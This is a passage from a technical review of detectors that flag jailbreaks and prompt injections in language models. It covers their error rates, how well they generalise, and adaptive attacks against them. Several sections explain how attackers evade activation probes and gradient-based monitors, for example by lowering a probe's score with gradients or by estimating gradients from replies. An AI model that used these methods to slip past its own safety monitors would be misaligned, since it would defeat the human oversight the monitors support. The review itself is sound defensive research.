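| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| Hidden State Filter | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

The thresholds transferred well to new prompts from Dolly but often badly to OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound alarming. The Hidden State Filter flagged nearly as many of these harmless prompts as it did jailbreaks. SelfDefend caught almost every jailbreak but would also block more than half of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

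Adding OR-Bench prompts to the training data as benign examples helped only a little. For the Hidden State Filter, false positives on OR-Bench fell from 32 to 27 percent, but jailbreak detection fell from 38 to 23 percent. Gradient Cuff's false positives fell from 12 to 8 percent and its detection rate from 90 to 85 percent. Gradient Cuff has no classifier to train, so the extra prompts could only raise its threshold, which lowers both rates. SelfDefend benefited most, with its false positive rate falling from 55 to 26 percent while it still caught 99 percent of the jailbreaks.

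Gradient Cuff's two sets of results are hard to reconcile. In the first test, its AUROC for GCG on Llama-2 was only 0.570. But a detector that catches 90 percent of jailbreaks while flagging 5 percent of benign prompts must have an AUROC of at least 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855, on those prompts. With 12 percent flagged, as on OR-Bench, the minimum is 0.79. This arithmetic is not in the paper.

Gradient Cuff's AUROCs may be low because the ToxicChat prompts are unusually difficult for it. They may also be low because an AUROC requires a single score, while Gradient Cuff uses a vote followed by a gradient norm. A prompt that the model always refuses has a flat refusal loss and a norm near zero, so ranking by norm alone would place some of the most obvious attacks among the safest prompts. SmoothLLM, which also relies on sampled replies, shows a similar mismatch, since it caught 95 percent of GCG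 jailbreaks at a 6 percent false positive rate in one test but had an AUROC of 0.551 in the other. The low AUROCs are therefore weaker evidence against Gradient Cuff than they appear.

### Counting the detector and the model separately

*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), proposes a common set of measures for jailbreak defences. It groups Gradient Cuff, GradSafe, Token Highlighter, JBShield and the Hidden State Filter as methods that act during the model's processing and need white-box access. It measures security by the attack success rate and the pass guardrail rate, which is the share of jailbreaks that the detector lets through, regardless of how the model responds.

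Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 jailbreaks, and a detector flags 40 of those 70 and none of the other 30. The detector adds no protection, because the attack success rate is 30 percent with or without it. But its pass guardrail rate is 60 percent, which makes it look useful. A detection rate that includes the model's refusals, like the one for Gradient Cuff, would be 70 percent and could make it look better still. Reporting both of the survey's measures, along with the attack success rate on the undefended model, avoids this confusion.

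The survey's test collection is also broader than most. It includes 1,000 jailbreaks that users had shared online, 315 multilingual prompts and 600 prompts for an attack that spreads a request over several turns. To measure false positives, it uses the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench. Separate error rates for these two sets would show whether a detector wrongly flags ordinary requests or only harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

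### Probes trained on one harmful dataset

Testing detectors on the same prompts makes their scores comparable, but it doesn't show how well they would work on prompts unlike their training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* for probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine on the last token's final-layer activation, using one benign and one harmful dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

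They then trained probes on benign Alpaca instructions and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the BeaverTailsEval probe caught 41.7 percent of AdvBench requests and the ForbiddenQuestions probe caught 15.2 percent. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, these rates fell to 16.7 and 0.4 percent.

Random guessing would flag half of the AdvBench requests, so a detection rate of 0.4 percent means the probe was responding to a feature they shared with benign prompts. That feature was probably sentence form. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the benign ones mostly instructions, while AdvBench consists of instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would score perfectly on its own datasets and classify nearly all of AdvBench as benign.

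These results also don't show whether a probe ranks prompts badly or only has a badly placed threshold. Suppose a probe flags scores above 0, and in its training data jailbreaks score about 4 and benign prompts about −4. If every score in a new dataset is 5 points lower, jailbreaks score about −1 and benign prompts about −9. The probe catches nothing, though it still ranks every jailbreak above every benign prompt and has an AUROC of 1. An operator could fix this probe by moving the threshold, but that wouldn't fix a probe that had learned the wrong distinction.

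### Words, sentence patterns and harm

To see how much a simple text classifier could achieve, Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes on single words and short sequences of words. This method adds up the evidence from each word w:

score = ln [P(harmful) / P(benign)] + Σ ln [P(w | harmful) / P(w | benign)]

If "steal" makes up 0.2 percent of the words in harmful prompts and 0.01 percent in benign ones, each occurrence adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the word counter's score. The word counter's accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and usually exceeded 95 percent, so near-perfect accuracy on familiar datasets is easy to get without a language model. Because the tests used only familiar datasets, they don't show that the probes rely on the same cues as the word counter.

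In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts but kept the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is "benign". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their sentence patterns as well. The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign dataset.

| Model and harmful dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
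| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The Llama probe flagged about four-fifths of the harmless requests that had the form of an AdvBench instruction, and almost none once GPT-4o had reworded them. This is strong evidence that sentence patterns influence these probes. Some of the cleaned prompts are oddly worded because GPT-4o had to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words. One example in its instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". But odd wording can't explain why the probe flagged so many of them.

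The experiments lack a control set of harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. If the probes failed to flag those too, they would be responding only to form, but if they caught most of them, form would be one cue among several. The probes also respond to vocabulary, since they flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe XSTest questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the first, middle and last layers, and in both base and chat models. However, when they asked three of the chat models whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5 percent of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. The benign prompts in that test came from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain few alarming words, and Llama-2 did much worse when Xie and colleagues asked it about XSTest. Still, the models evidently had information about harm that the probes hadn't learned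 to use.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Probes do considerably better when trained on more varied data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary questions, emails and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the data an AI system processes. Fomin trained a logistic regression probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

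Fomin's study and the one by Wang and colleagues both used the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and had three test sets in common, so their results are roughly comparable.

| Test set | Trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | Trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | Trained on all of Fomin's other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench: caught | 41.7% | 15.2% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench: caught | 29.0% | 7.5% | 42.8% |
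| Dolly (benign): passed | 86.0% | 94.2% | 99.6% |

Fomin's better results are probably due mainly to more varied training data, though the classifiers differ too. When the training set includes many kinds of benign and malicious prompts, a cue such as sentence form predicts the label less well. His probe still missed more than half of HarmBench.

Random splits would have hidden the drop in performance on unfamiliar datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when Fomin divided all the prompts at random into five parts and tested on each in turn, but 0.912 with whole datasets left out. It fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model. A partial test on Llama-3.3-70B gave 0.910, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

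With a random split, a probe can score well by learning to recognize datasets. Six of Fomin's datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so recognizing one of them reveals the label. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activation 89.1 percent of the time. Dataset recognition doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, though. Accuracy also fell, from 94.5 to 69.1 percent, when the probe wasn't trained on one dataset that is half benign and half malicious, where recognizing the dataset wouldn't reveal the label.

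Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified which dataset a prompt came from, but this lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.75 percentage points. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Information about a prompt's source evidently overlaps with information about whether it is malicious, so deleting one damages the other. Six other standard remedies, such as giving some training prompts more weight, added at most 0.7 points. A more flexible classifier, a small neural network, did worse than the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.841 compared with 0.912.

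### Probes compared with text filters

Fomin also compared his probe with detectors that use only text. The probe figures below again come from datasets left out of its training. He used a threshold of 0.9, which gave the probe a false positive rate close to Llama Guard's. For the "Llama as judge" column, he asked Llama-3.1-8B for a verdict on each prompt.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as judge | Probe |
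| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect prompt injections caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The probe catches twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard, but Llama Guard is much better on undisguised harmful requests, so using both could be useful. The probe and the judge use the same model, but the probe does no better on jailbreaks and much worse on harmful requests. The probe's clearest advantage is on indirect injections, where the judge's performance depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Across four versions of those instructions, the judge caught between 11 and 93 percent of the injections, but the version that caught the most also flagged 18.9 percent of benign prompts.

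### Good rankings with few detections

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for probes on unfamiliar datasets. David and Fomin tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B and two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using nine datasets containing malicious prompts and again leaving out one dataset at a time. The AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the probes caught less than a quarter of the malicious prompts in 18 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

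David and Fomin could improve this by adding an instruction after the user's text before reading the activation. The instruction asks the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The software removes it before the model answers the user. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset left out | AUROC, no instruction | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught with the instruction |
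| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 0.983 | 77.7% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.809 | 24.2% | 44.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.917 | 18.0% | 42.7% |
| Mosscap (prompt injection and leaks) | 0.828 | 4.9% | 31.6% |

Without the instruction, the probe has an AUROC of 0.917 on WildJailbreak but catches fewer than one in five of its jailbreaks. Averaged over the nine datasets, the instruction raised detection at 1 percent false positives by about 20 percentage points on Llama and 24 on Gemma. On Qwen, the average gain was less than 5 points, and detection of Mosscap prompts fell from 14.9 to 0.5 percent.

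Asking the model to classify the prompt as "A" or "B", without explaining what the letters meant, improved the AUROC almost as much as naming the real categories. On Llama, though, it lowered detection at a 1 percent false positive rate by 8 points, so the real names matter when false alarms have to be rare.

The instruction may help by making different attacks shift the activations in more similar directions. For each dataset, David and Fomin subtracted Gemma's average benign activation from its average malicious one. The resulting directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.18 without an instruction and 0.90 with a request to classify the prompt. The request also helped a direction computed from all but one dataset separate malicious from benign prompts in the remaining one, raising the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93. Llama and Qwen already scored 0.93 and 0.96 on this test without an instruction,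 which leaves their weak detection at strict thresholds unexplained.

A deployed probe would probably do somewhat worse than the 1 percent figures suggest. Those figures use the best threshold for the benign prompts in the test, but an operator has to choose a threshold in advance from other traffic. In Fomin's earlier study, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.4 percent of the Dolly prompts and 17.4 percent of the Enron emails when it hadn't trained on them. An email service that used Dolly to set its threshold could therefore have about 40 times as many false alarms as it expected. An operator can measure the false alarm rate on a sample of its own benign traffic. Measuring how many new attacks the probe misses is harder because it requires examples of those attacks.

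### New attacks, languages and longer inputs

Leaving out a dataset doesn't necessarily test a probe on a new kind of attack. When Fomin left out AdvBench, HarmBench remained in the training data, and both contain plain harmful requests. Leaving out every dataset with such requests would be a harder test. The results also vary between models in ways that couldn't have been predicted from the training scores. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections aimed at AI agents, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

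MTK provides better evidence on new jailbreak techniques because its reference bank contains no jailbreaks, so all ten attacks were unfamiliar. A test that also used new harmful requests would show how much MTK benefits from the AdvBench requests in its bank.

There is little evidence on how well these detectors work across languages. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with English prompts. Zhang and colleagues included requests translated into Zulu, a language with little training data, and the older detectors' results varied widely between models. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.943 on Vicuna and 0.524 on Llama-3, while GradSafe scored 0.733 on Llama-2 and 0.215 on Vicuna. MTK scored at least 0.910 on all four models.

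Even MTK's result may partly reflect the language of the prompts. The benign prompts came from ToxicChat and OR-Bench, which are mainly in English, so a detector could do well by flagging anything in Zulu. Testing on harmless questions in Zulu would rule this out and show whether a Zulu speaker could use the service without constant refusals.

Longer inputs raise a similar problem. David and Fomin tested single chat messages and describe any extension to conversations, tool calls, tables or code as conjecture. In Sheta and Masoudi's tests of GradSafe, a threshold tuned on short, model-written chats flagged most real conversations, which is a reason to be cautious about such extensions.

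## Tests by attackers who know the detector

Detectors often fail on unfamiliar prompts. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for such failures deliberately, and researchers call this an adaptive attack. Its success depends partly on what the attacker can see.

### Three kinds of attacker

The best-equipped attacker has the protected model's weights and a copy of the detector, including its thresholds. This attacker can compute every score and gradient locally, try as many prompts as the hardware allows and send only one that worked. Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker in their tests of MTK and competing detectors. The assumption is realistic for an open model deployed with a published detector, but it is a worst case for a private model.

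A second attacker has only an open model similar to the one under attack. Someone attacking a private model built on LLaMA-2, for example, could practise on the public version. This attacker also needs a stand-in for the detector. Qian and colleagues note that their Hidden State Filter doesn't generalize across models, so a filter trained on the public model would be only a rough guide to what the real filter flags.

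A third attacker sees only refusals and answers, which is enough to run PAIR and TAP. If a detector is running, these attacks search for prompts that get past both the detector and the model, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works. Gradient Cuff returns the same sentence for every prompt it flags, so if the model words its own refusals differently, the attacker can tell which of the two stopped a prompt. An operator can prevent this by using the same wording for both.

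### Lowering the score and keeping the answer

A linear probe's score depends smoothly on the activation it reads, and so on the token embeddings that produce that activation. An attacker who has the weights can therefore use the chain rule to find the direction in which a small change to the embeddings would lower the score. GCG already uses gradients to make an agreeable reply more likely, and in principle an attacker can lower the probe's score at the same time.

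A little geometry shows how small the necessary change may be. The distance from an activation h to the probe's flat boundary is

|w · h + b| / ‖w‖

In the earlier example with the weights (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), the flagged prompt had a weighted sum of 1.08. Dividing that by the length of the weight vector, 1.53, shows that the activation lies 0.71 from the boundary. To avoid being flagged, an attacker has to move the activation that far in one direction, but can move it any distance in the other two without changing the score. In Llama-2-7B, there are 4,095 such directions. Adding more boundaries doesn't necessarily help much. SaP is a detector that flags activations outside a region bounded by many flat surfaces, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker still has substantial freedom inside that region.

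A real attack is harder than this picture suggests because the attacker can choose only the tokens, and there may be no sequence of tokens that produces the activation they want. The prompt also has to get a useful answer to a harmful request, because a low score on a harmless question doesn't help the attacker.

Evading the detector conflicts with getting a harmful answer only if the model needs the information the detector reads to write that answer. In that case, lowering the score will spoil the answer. A detector that looks for signs of an upcoming refusal seems especially vulnerable, because a jailbreak has to suppress the refusal anyway. Harmfulness may be harder to hide, since the model has to understand a request to fulfil it. But in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, persuasion prompts sometimes reversed the harmfulness signal, so hiding it isn't impossible.

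### Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter

Hu and colleagues built adaptive versions of PAIR, TAP and GCG to attack models protected by Gradient Cuff. Adaptive GCG uses the model's weights and the detector's settings, while the other two need only the model's replies. The table shows refusal rates in percent, with their reported errors.

| Attack | LLaMA-2: ordinary | LLaMA-2: adaptive | Vicuna: ordinary | Vicuna: adaptive |
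| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 77.8 ± 4.2 | 69.4 ± 4.6 | 35.6 ± 4.8 |
| TAP | 95.0 ± 2.2 | 89.8 ± 3.0 | 57.0 ± 5.0 | 56.2 ± 5.0 |
| GCG | 98.8 ± 1.1 | 98.6 ± 1.2 | 89.2 ± 3.1 | 88.0 ± 3.2 |

Only one of these changes, the 33.8-point drop for PAIR on Vicuna, clearly exceeds noise. The error of a difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For this drop it is 6.6 points, so the drop is about five times its error. The next largest change, 5.2 points for TAP on LLaMA-2, is only 1.4 times its error and could be due to chance. The other four are smaller than their errors.

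The only clear change was in the share of PAIR prompts that Vicuna answered, which rose from 31 to 64 percent, and the attack needed no access to the weights. Hu and colleagues call the effect of adaptive PAIR and TAP mild, which is fair for the other three results but not for this one. They counted refusals by keyword, so some of the prompts that got through may have received harmless or useless replies. It is also unclear why TAP, which works in a similar way, gained nothing on Vicuna.

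The GCG result doesn't rule out a stronger adaptive attack that evades the detector. On Vicuna, the adaptive attack lowered the median gradient norm from 876 to 636, but even the 25th percentile, at 375, was almost three times the detection threshold of 131. Hu and colleagues say the adaptive search is much harder to complete because the suffix has to meet an extra requirement. That is plausible, but a longer or better search might have lowered the norms further.

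The reported errors don't cover this possibility. They match what chance would produce with 100 prompts and don't measure how good the attack was. Hu and colleagues also describe the GCG suffix as universal. If all 100 prompts shared one suffix, each GCG figure depends on the outcome of a single search.

Hu and colleagues tested Token Highlighter against adaptive versions of GCG and TAP. On Vicuna, the attack success rate rose by 10 percentage points for GCG and 4 for TAP. On LLaMA-2, it rose by 2 points for GCG and 1 for TAP. The 10-point increase is large compared with the average success rate on Vicuna in the main tests, which was 14 percent over all six attacks, though Hu and colleagues describe all these increases as minor.

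With 100 prompts, a rise from 14 to 24 percent would be a little less than twice its standard error. The GCG result is therefore suggestive at best, and the smaller changes could easily be noise. Hu and colleagues used one random seed for all the experiments, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### JBShield

In the JBShield paper, Zhang and colleagues tested five models with attacks based on AutoDAN, GCG and LLMFuzzer, another automated tool for varying prompts. They generated 50 adaptive prompts per model with each attack. The average success rates were 3.6 percent for AutoDAN, 4.0 percent for GCG and 0.4 percent for LLMFuzzer. (The paper's text gives 0.4 percent for AutoDAN, but the figures in its table average 3.6.) The highest rate for any one model was 18 percent, or 9 of 50 prompts, for AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B.

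These rates are low, but the adaptive GCG attack seems to have been weak. In the paper's main test of JBShield's mitigation step, ordinary GCG prompts generated against the defended model succeeded 36 percent of the time on Mistral-7B and 18 percent on Vicuna-7B. The adaptive version succeeded 14 percent of the time on Mistral-7B and never on Vicuna-7B. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so a well-tuned adaptive version should do at least as well. Unless the two tests counted success differently, the adaptive figures understate what an informed attacker could do.

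The results also don't show how well the detector itself performed, because either detection or mitigation can keep the attack success rate low. The table's caption names the detection step, but the text describes attacks designed to evade the mitigation step.

### Attacks by a competitor

Zhang and colleagues attacked their own detector, MTK, and four other internal detectors. They set the thresholds as in their OR-Bench test and adapted GCG to each detector. In the table, an attack counts as successful if it jailbreaks the model, even if the detector flags it. For comparison, the first column shows the detection rates on ordinary GCG prompts from the OR-Bench test.

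| Detector | Llama-2: ordinary, flagged | Llama-2: adaptive, flagged | Llama-2: adaptive, success | Vicuna: adaptive, flagged | Vicuna: adaptive, success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 81% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| Hidden State Filter | 38% | 28% | 67% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 57% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 72% | 85% | 88% |

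The attacks nearly eliminated detection by HiddenDetect and SaP while still jailbreaking the model most of the time, so an attacker can evidently evade these detectors and still get an answer. Of the five detectors, HiddenDetect, which relies on refusal words, had the highest attack success rate on Llama-2. This fits the idea that hiding a refusal and jailbreaking the model are partly the same task.

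HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.954 on ordinary GCG prompts for Vicuna, so adaptation must explain its drop to zero. GradSafe's accuracy on ordinary GCG prompts for Vicuna was already zero in tests by JBShield's developers, so its zero against adaptive attacks need not be a result of adaptation.

MTK held up much better, though its detection rate on Llama-2 still fell from 95 to 76 percent. Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks against MTK on that model, each with nine levels of emphasis on evasion. In one attack, raising the emphasis from lowest to highest reduced MTK's detection rate from 80 to 29 percent, but it also reduced the attack success rate from 62 to 21 percent.

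The paper's average detection rate of 85 percent is somewhat inflated because six of its 27 settings are ones in which no attack jailbroke the model and MTK flagged every prompt. An attacker would never choose those settings, and without them the average is 81 percent. The samples may also have been small. For one of the three attacks, all nine detection rates are consistent with samples of 21 prompts, where one prompt changes the rate by nearly 5 points.

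Zhang and colleagues estimate the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection by multiplying two rates:

evasion success = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

For MTK, the estimated share of attacks that both jailbreak the model and escape detection never exceeds 19 percent. This estimate multiplies the success rate by the miss rate, which assumes that the two are independent. In one setting, 38 percent of attacks jailbroke the model and MTK missed 48 percent. The product is 18 percent, but the true share could be anything from zero to 38 percent (a range not given in the paper), depending on how many of the successful prompts also escaped. Counting those prompts directly would give the true share. For HiddenDetect, the assumption hardly matters because almost every prompt escaped.

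Reading many layers may have helped MTK, but Zhang and colleagues designed both the detector and the attacks on it, so the comparison with other detectors isn't neutral. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe on a single middle layer failed on every adaptive prompt.

### Why an inventor's failed attack is weak evidence

Adaptive attacks can prove that a defence has a weakness but not that it has none, because a different attack or more effort might succeed where one failed. The people who design a defence also have little reason to keep attacking it after their first attempts fail, and they may have less practice at breaking defences than at building them.

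This problem has a long history in research on image classifiers. Researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks, and got round all of them.

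That history is a good reason to give less weight to an inventor's failure to break their own detector than to an outsider's failure to break it. It doesn't prove that language-model detectors will fail in the same way, because text is harder to optimize than an image. A token can only be swapped for another token, while a pixel can change by a tiny amount. But published attacks have already used optimization to defeat activation monitors, including JBShield's detector, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026).

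### When there is no gradient to follow

Some detectors, including Gradient Cuff and MTK, have no exact gradient for an attacker to use. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes MTK hard to optimize against directly. Lacking an exact gradient does make a detector harder to attack, but it doesn't by itself make it robust, because prompts that evade the detector may still exist.

An attacker who can't compute a gradient directly can estimate it by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. Gradient Cuff estimates the gradient of the refusal loss in the same way. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that others had used similar estimates to attack models whose internals they couldn't see. Pin-Yu Chen, one of Gradient Cuff's inventors, was the lead author of a 2017 paper on such an attack. Randomness in the score makes these estimates noisier, but averaging repeated runs reduces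 the noise.

An attacker can also replace a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation. MTK's sorting step has no useful gradient, but the activations and distances it sorts do. Zhang and colleagues used approximations in their attacks on MTK, so a failed attack could mean either that MTK is robust or that the approximations were poor.

An attacker can also work without gradients. The most damaging attack on Gradient Cuff was adaptive PAIR, which needs only replies. The missing gradient mainly increases the computation an attack requires. Someone practising on a copy of Gradient Cuff may need up to 110 replies to evaluate one candidate prompt, while a linear probe needs a single forward pass.

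### How defenders can respond

Operators can make adaptive attacks harder by keeping the weights private, training probes on evasive prompts, combining different detectors or limiting repeated attempts. The tests above don't directly measure how much any of these helps, though some results give an indication.

If a model's weights are private, an attacker can't compute its exact gradients. The attacker can still optimize a prompt on an open model and hope that it transfers, but this often fails. Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B, for example, refused most of the GCG prompts made for Vicuna even without a detector. A private model that is closely related to an open one would probably be easier to attack. Keeping the weights private doesn't directly protect against attacks like PAIR, and neither does keeping the detector's thresholds and training data secret.

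Adversarial training means generating prompts that evade a probe, adding them to its training data as malicious examples, and repeating the process with the new probe. This should work best if evasive prompts have something in common. There is some evidence that ordinary jailbreaks do. When JBShield's developers calibrated their detector on one attack and tested it on another, its accuracy on Mistral-7B was mostly above 0.84. Puzzler was one exception, with an F1 score below 0.2. But none of those prompts was designed to evade JBShield, and an attacker can adapt again after each round of training. A linear probe also has only one flat boundary, so moving it to catch new attacks may let old ones through or flag more harmless prompts.

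Combining detectors works best if one catches the prompts that another misses. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the perplexity filter was the most effective defence against adaptive GCG, because suffixes optimized against Gradient Cuff were still mostly gibberish. Against adaptive PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, the filter refused only about 20 percent on Vicuna, a figure inferred from the reported ratio between the two defences. Adding the filter to Gradient Cuff would therefore help least against PAIR, the attack Gradient Cuff handles worst. A detector that classifies prompts by meaning, such as Llama Guard, might complement Gradient Cuff better.

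If either of two detectors can block a prompt, an attacker has to evade both, but two detectors that each flag 5 percent of benign prompts could together flag as many as 10 percent. JBShield instead requires both of its scores to be high, so an attacker only has to lower one.

Limiting repeated attempts is aimed at attackers who learn from replies. PAIR made up to 60 attempts per request in the Gradient Cuff experiments. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

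1 − 0.98ᵏ

which is 70 percent for 60 attempts and about 10 percent for five. PAIR's later attempts build on earlier ones, so the real benefit of stopping it early could be larger. An operator could, for example, suspend an account after several flagged prompts, though this would also lock out some harmless users if the false positive rate is high. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts. And a limit does little against someone who has the weights and the detector, because that attacker can do all the searching offline and may need only one attempt.

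## Access, computing cost and use in production

Operators can use an internal detector only if they have the right access to the model and enough compute to run the detector on every prompt. Detectors differ greatly in both requirements. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have both published accounts of detectors for their own services, chose probes, the kind that needs the least compute.

### Who can run a detector

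Only the developer of a closed model can run these detectors on it, because its API normally doesn't give customers hidden activations or gradients and doesn't accept altered token embeddings. Customers can still run one part of Gradient Cuff, the vote, which needs only ten replies and a search for refusal phrases. On Vicuna, though, the vote alone stopped few attacks beyond those the model would have refused anyway.

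A customer could instead run a detector on an open model and forward only the prompts that pass to the closed model. This might work for a probe that recognizes harmful content. Gradient Cuff would be less suitable, because it would measure how readily the open model refuses a prompt, and the closed model may behave quite differently.

Even for operators with full access to the model, a probe is easier to install than a gradient method. Software for serving models usually runs only forward passes and discards each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A probe can read the activations before they are discarded, but a gradient method needs software that keeps them for a backward pass. GradSafe also produces a gradient as large as the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient takes 14 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, unless the software processes it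 one layer at a time.

### The cost of one reply

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in a forward pass. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads a 200-token prompt and writes a 300-token reply therefore processes 500 tokens at about 14 billion operations each, or 7 trillion in total. The table shows how much computation each detector would add. These figures are rough calculations, not measurements.

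| Detector | What it needs from the model | Extra operations | Compared with the reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient Cuff | Sampled replies, including replies to altered embeddings | Up to 770 trillion | 110 times |
| GradSafe | Gradients for the weights | 8 trillion | 1.2 times |
| Token Highlighter | Gradients for the token embeddings, and a reply to altered embeddings | 6 trillion | 0.8 times |
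| HiddenDetect | Activations in 14 layers and the output matrix | 4 billion | 1/1,900 |
| MTK | Activations in every layer | 0.6 billion | 1/11,000 |
| One-layer linear probe | Activations in one layer | 1.6 million | 1/4,300,000 |

The figure for Gradient Cuff is an upper limit. It falls to about 70 times the computation of a normal reply if each version of the prompt is processed only once for its ten replies. An operator could also cut off each sampled reply after 20 tokens, since refusals usually come at the start. This would reduce the figure to about nine times, but might miss refusals that come later.

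Token Highlighter runs one forward and one backward pass over the prompt and its agreeable sentence, which takes roughly as much computation as one extra reply. GradSafe takes a little more because it also needs gradients for the weights. It is also harder to run for many users at once, because a backward pass over several prompts normally adds their weight gradients together, and GradSafe has to compare each prompt's gradient separately. Token Highlighter avoids this problem because each prompt has its own token embeddings.

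A separate filter can need less computation than these gradient methods. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, would need about 3.2 trillion operations to read the same prompt, roughly half as many as Token Highlighter. The gradient methods do save the memory that a second model would occupy.

The one-layer probe needs almost no computation. It multiplies each of 4,096 activations by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 8,000 operations per token, or under 2 million if it reads all 200 tokens of the prompt.

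### Measured running times

Hu and colleagues timed Gradient Cuff and two other defences on Vicuna-7B, using one A800 GPU:

| Defence | Time per prompt | GPU memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.41 s | 26.1 GB |
| Perplexity filter | 0.44 s | 26.1 GB |
| SmoothLLM | 4.24 s | 42.8 GB |
| Gradient Cuff | 4.59 s | 42.4 GB |

Gradient Cuff samples 110 replies but takes only 11 times as long as using no defence, because the GPU generates the replies in batches. When a GPU generates a single reply, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. In a batch, it can use each weight for many replies at once with little extra delay.

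The main text of the Gradient Cuff paper gives a more favourable figure, that ten times as many queries increase the running time by only 1.3 times. The 1.3 covers only the added time. On LLaMA-2, the ten replies for the vote took 0.97 seconds, which is 2.3 times as long as the 0.42 seconds for one reply. The figure also applies only to prompts that the vote refuses, few of which are harmless.

The replies in the LLaMA-2 test must have been short. An A800 can read about 2 trillion bytes per second from its memory, and a 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 billion bytes at 16-bit precision. Reading all the weights for one new token therefore takes at least 0.007 seconds, so the GPU could have generated at most 60 tokens in 0.42 seconds. A 300-token reply would take at least 2.1 seconds. If Gradient Cuff still multiplied the time by 11, the user would wait more than 20 seconds before seeing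 the first word. (This estimate is not in the paper.)

Batching also helps less on a busy service, because the GPU is already generating replies for many users at once and the detector's 110 replies would take up capacity those users need. The number of operations would then be a better guide to the load on the operator's hardware than the measured time.

### When attacks are rare

False alarms add to the cost. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them malicious, and uses Gradient Cuff with the rates that Hu and colleagues measured on Vicuna, 74.3 percent detection and 3.4 percent false positives. The results would be:

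malicious prompts caught: 100 × 0.743 ≈ 74

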